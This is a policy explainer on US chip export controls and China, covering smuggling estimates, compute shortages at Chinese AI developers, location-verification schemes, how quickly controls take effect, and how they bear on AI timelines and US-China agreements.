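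**Stockpiled and smuggled chips** would help explain the small gap only if China had many more chips than analysts think, because analysts already try to include them in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI's highest plausible figure for smuggling is about 940,000 H100e above its median. Adding those chips to the Institute for Progress's total for China would raise that total by a fifth and shorten the predicted delay by less than a month. Even if Chinese developers had twice as many chips as analysts believe, the predicted delay would shrink by only about three months.

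### Where the shortage shows

Benchmarks test a finished model, but they don't measure how many people a company can serve with it or how many experiments the company can run to build the next one. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China's AI industry needed the equivalent of at least 431,000 H100 chips to run its models and other AI systems, but only about 128,000 for training. A company short of chips can therefore give priority to training its best model, so its users will notice the shortage before it lowers the company's benchmark scores.

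Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3 suggests a chip shortage. NDTV reports that the company planned to sell separate memberships for general use and for coding, which would help it manage its computing power. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage because most of them give their best models away.

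Release dates are a more direct sign. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. Chips available in China could not make up the difference, and the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, which was to have about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It has instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. One source blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation and said the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

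Replacing the rented chips with Chinese ones has been difficult. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips delayed a model in 2025, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). More recently, the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, Chinese chips can already train large models, and the main problem is their limited supply.

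Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, and checked the result against the substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

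Epoch AI found that the largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. The record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100e, by early 2028. Over the same period, the record would grow nearly fivefold at its recent pace. This comparison covers what Huawei can build with its own chips, but Chinese developers have also had access to newer Nvidia chips abroad, which is one reason their models are not also two years behind.

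Horinger is nevertheless large enough to train a good model. At 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, its chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. A Chinese company could therefore train such a model there in that time if it had Anthropic's methods and software that worked well on Huawei's chips. It would have much more trouble finding enough chips to run the experiments that produced those methods, or to serve the model to hundreds of millions of people.

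## What chip restrictions can and cannot control in frontier AI development

Chip controls have probably kept Chinese developers some months further behind. A government might also want to use them to slow AI development everywhere, set safety conditions for anyone who uses a lot of computing power, or check that other countries are keeping an agreement. Each aim depends on the cooperation of different countries, and a control that works for one aim may be useless for another.

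### The case for governing AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through computing power. Developing a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and two people can't use the same capacity at once.

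"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" names four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Computing power is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, because only a few companies can make the best chips.

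Large data centres have stayed easy to find. Epoch AI estimated the size of Huawei's site at Horinger from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Individual chips are much harder to trace, as Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors show. Sastry and colleagues warned that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owners run there.

Even a small hidden share of the world's chips can be a large number. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled into China. A single developer with all of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 11 days, running the chips at 40% of their rated speed, but they are scattered among many buyers.

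Restricting people's access to chips does not stop them from obtaining models trained on those chips. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a copy. The files for the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Measurement has turned out to be harder than the 2024 argument suggested. Estimates of the computing power available to Chinese companies differ by a factor of two, and training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. In October 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than anyone had used until then. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below that threshold.

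Chip supply is still highly concentrated worldwide, but less so for China. Chinese companies were on course to supply nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Sastry and colleagues had warned that denying a country chips could eventually lead it to build a separate supply chain.

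Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, which would require about 48,000 H100s for a month. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, about 220 H100s would be enough three years later. At that rate, no chip control can keep a fixed level of ability out of reach for long. But the most capable models of the day may still need far more computing power than most developers have, so a control can keep a rival behind the frontier for much longer.

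### Delaying a rival

To delay China, Washington needs help from the countries that make chipmaking machines, memory and chips, mainly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but it doesn't need China's consent. This is mainly why delay is the only use of chip controls that governments have tried on a large scale.

American export controls do not restrict developers in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. The controls may even speed these developers up, because they can buy chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold to China. Export controls can reduce the danger from Chinese military use of AI, for example, but they do not stop an American company from building a dangerous model first.

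If American developers are seven months ahead, they could in principle spend some of those months on safety testing without being overtaken. President Trump has ruled out using the lead this way. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the race with China is now used to oppose safety rules at home. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025 but did not pass, warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri replies that technical leads disappear within months, so gaining one is not worth giving up safety rules. As evidence, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage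 gaps on benchmarks can be misleading, but a lead of seven months is short enough for his argument to hold.

Supporters of controls could argue that a longer lead would make safety rules politically easier, since the United States could adopt them with less fear of falling behind. This could happen, but it depends on how American politicians use the lead, and so far they have mostly used it as a reason to develop AI faster.

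### Slowing the whole frontier

Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to slow AI development everywhere by limiting chips. The simpler one is a yearly quota on AI chip production. Prices would rise, which would hurt universities and small companies most. Chipmakers would probably lose money and lobby against the quota. They would also build fewer factories, so governments could not quickly raise output if they changed their minds.

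The other is a compute reserve. One or more governments would buy most of the best chips at market prices, then sell or rent them out at whatever pace they considered safe. Chipmakers would keep their income and their reason to invest. But if the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 cost $40,000 each, buying them all would cost about $236 billion, though the reserve could recover some of that through sales and rent. The reserve would also give its managers enormous power over who can develop AI.

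Because so few companies make the best chips, the United States, Taiwan and a few allies could limit most of the world's supply without China's agreement. Chinese factories couldn't quickly replace the lost supply. Even if Nvidia had produced half as much in 2026, Huawei's output would have been less than 8% of Nvidia's. The obstacle is that these governments would also lose the most from limiting supply.

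Even a complete halt to production would leave all the installed chips running. The world's AI computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold over the same period, the combined gain was equivalent to having about 16 times as many chips. Without any new chips, the gain would still have been sixfold. Progress would have slowed by only about a third on a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant scale for the delay between developers. The real slowdown would be somewhat larger because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms.

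Installed chips would also last for years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that operators of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre replaced only about 0.45% of them a year. Frontier developers usually stop using a chip after about four years because better ones are on sale. Without better ones, they would presumably keep their old chips much longer.

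A government that wants to slow development further has to regulate how people use the chips they already own, which requires domestic law in the case of American data centres.

### Granting access on conditions

A supplier can also sell chips to a country on the condition that the country follows certain rules. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, recommends giving partner countries enough computing power for most purposes while keeping the largest training centres in the United States and its closest allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with security terms still to be settled.

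This needs cooperation from the buyer's government and the companies that run the data centres. The supplier keeps some leverage after each delivery because the buyer will want the next generation of chips. Losing future deliveries is a real threat to a country that hopes to stay near the frontier, but a much weaker one to a country that only wants to run existing models.

The conditions Egan discusses are mainly meant to stop chips, and the models trained on them, from reaching China. A supplier could also ask for tests for dangerous abilities before a company trains or releases a model. Sastry and colleagues mention the possibility of withholding chips from countries that don't regulate AI. But the US government would find it awkward to demand rules abroad that American developers don't have to follow.

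Strict conditions can also drive buyers away. Egan notes that even close American allies have called for computing power from outside the United States. For now they have few places to get it, since Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. The greater problem may be that buyers don't trust the terms to last. Washington dropped its worldwide licensing rule within months of announcing it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chatham House argues that such swings give other countries good reason to build AI systems that Washington doesn't control.

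### Helping to verify an agreement

Barnett describes an agreement under which governments ban training runs above a certain size. To enforce the ban, they move all large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory so that only those data centres receive them. They also restrict research that would make the size limit ineffective, such as work on more efficient training. Each country lets the others check that it is complying.

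The United States, China and any other country that hosts many chips would have to take part. Export controls alone do not achieve this, but they give officials practice in tracking chips. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make advanced chips.

Some of the monitoring technology is at an early stage. Neither China nor the United States would trust the other's chips to record their own work accurately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment outside the chips that records what enters and leaves a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automatically checking users' prompts and the models' answers for banned research.

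Both methods work only in data centres that a country has declared. A government could break the agreement by developing better algorithms in a small secret data centre and then training a model there. The less computation a dangerous model requires, the smaller that data centre can be.

Smuggled chips often have no reliable records, so a ban that many people evade leaves behind a stock of chips that inspectors would later struggle to find.

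Such an agreement also has to come early. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, and inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips that could run it. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, Barnett suggests they could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would also stop them from using the harmless models that ran on those chips.

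### Checking where chips are

Location checks could help enforce both export controls and an international agreement. Nvidia's newest chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. A trusted server at a known location sends a chip a message and times its signed reply to estimate how far away the chip could be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of checking a chip that should be in Malaysia.

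Timing a chip's reply to a server shows the maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so every 100 kilometres of distance adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

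Internet traffic rarely takes the most direct route, so the server has to allow extra time for a chip's reply. A smuggler with an unusually fast private connection could use that allowance to make a chip seem closer than it is, and someone who took over the server could fake the result. The checks also cannot locate a chip while it is in a warehouse or on a ship, although a chip that never starts replying would be suspicious.

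Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is tiny next to the value of the chips. Other methods are slower but harder to fool in some respects. Officials could choose chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If a tenth of an owner's chips were missing, a request for 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. Ordinary inspections can be easy to deceive. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers.

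Nvidia long resisted compulsory checks, but on 30 November 2026 it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, which covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. That is less than 2% of the chips Nvidia is expected to ship this year.

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but it can't switch the chip off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced chips to confirm a valid licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This would give the US government control over chips after they are sold, though probably only over new ones designed for it. It would also frighten buyers. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia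 whether its location feature could be a back door, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. An off switch would seem to confirm that fear, and anyone who hacked it could shut down data centres around the world.

### How long a control takes to affect models

A common argument against chip controls is that they can't matter whether AI progress is fast or slow. If AI can soon do its own research, decisions about chip factories will come too late. If progress is slow, models will spread everywhere, and countries will gain more from using AI well than from owning the chips.

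A ban on finished chips affects AI development sooner than a ban on the machines used to make them. Without a chip ban, a company might need 6–12 months to get chips delivered and installed, then another 6–18 months to develop a model on them. So a ban should start to affect new models within one to two and a half years, and could affect how many people a company can serve even sooner. The ban on selling EUV chipmaking machines to China began in 2019, and by 2023 it was clearly limiting what SMIC could make. The effect on models comes a year or two after the effect on chips.

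| Control tightened in December 2026 | Time before it affects new models | First effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Months, once existing contracts end | 2027 |
| Finished chips | 1–2.5 years | 2028 to mid-2029 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 2 years to use up stockpiles, then 1–2 more | Around 2030 |
| Chipmaking machines | About 4 years to limit chip production, then 1–2 more | Around 2032 |

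These are rough estimates of when an effect would begin. The largest effect would come later, especially for controls on chipmaking machines, because factories would fall further behind each year. Stockpiling before a control begins would delay both the start and the peak of its effect.

A country needs chips to run AI models as well as to train them, so how much it can use AI depends on its access to chips. If two countries had equally good models and one had ten times as many chips, it could run about ten times as many copies. The country with fewer chips could rent more from abroad, but only if the supplier allowed it.

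### Why the answer depends on AI timelines

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left for slow controls to work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, seemed to be "happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

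Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he thought human-level AI was about three decades away. By November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040, though he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Full automation is harder than replacing AI researchers, so the two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest.

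If the AI Futures Project is right, a ban adopted today on chipmaking machines would start to affect Chinese models about five years too late, and even a new ban on chips would barely matter. Limits on rented chips could still make a difference. Controls that governments adopted years ago would also matter, because those controls helped determine how many chips each country has now. Chips might matter more than ever in 2027 if companies could use them to run thousands of AI researchers.

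If Erdil's median is right, a machine ban could affect models for about eight years before full automation, unless China builds good replacements first. Brown expects China to make good DUV machines in large numbers some time in the 2030s, which would shorten that period. Machine controls are therefore most valuable if the decisive years come in the early or middle 2030s, after the controls have taken effect but before China has caught up.

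The shorter forecast relies heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic's development has roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Mother Jones notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the finding. Forecasts have also moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

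The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and says a good plan has to work whether or not it does. For chip policy, this supports tightening slow-acting and fast-acting controls together. Someone who puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at 40% still sees a 60% chance that a ban on chipmaking machines will have more time to work.

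### Does using chips against a rival make an agreement harder?

A short timeline also makes it more urgent to know whether chip controls help or harm the chances of an agreement with China. The controls can harm those chances by creating distrust. At AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the United States lifting its chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times.

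By September 2026 this condition seemed to have disappeared. Chinese negotiators did not raise the controls in that month's AI talks, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. In November, days after Washington restricted chip rentals, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. But neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

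None of these agreements requires either country to limit its training runs or admit inspectors, so they are weak evidence about an agreement that would. They do show that chip controls don't prevent all cooperation on AI.

The calm may also mean that the controls have lost value in negotiations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributes the calm to China's growing confidence in its own chips. Beijing has allowed only a few companies to buy limited numbers of H200s, so an offer of more would probably win few concessions. The United States hasn't made such an offer. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said it had taken controls related to national security "off the table" in the September talks.

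The United States still has things that China wants and that it could offer in an agreement. EUV machines would be very valuable to China, but the sale would be almost impossible to reverse if the agreement failed. Access to rented chips is probably a better offer, because Chinese developers badly want it, the provider can end it at any time, and inspectors could monitor the data centres.

A lead in computing power can also change how much each country wants an agreement to limit frontier training. The leader would give up more under such a limit, so chip controls may make Beijing more willing to accept one and Washington less willing. Trump said of the Chinese in September, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

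Controls on finished chips and on chipmaking machines probably affect a future agreement differently. A ban on chips encourages smuggling and gives Chinese companies more reason to build their own factories, and both would give inspectors more to find. A ban on machines makes those factories harder to build. If it succeeds, inspectors would have fewer production lines to watch, although China would still have to let them in.
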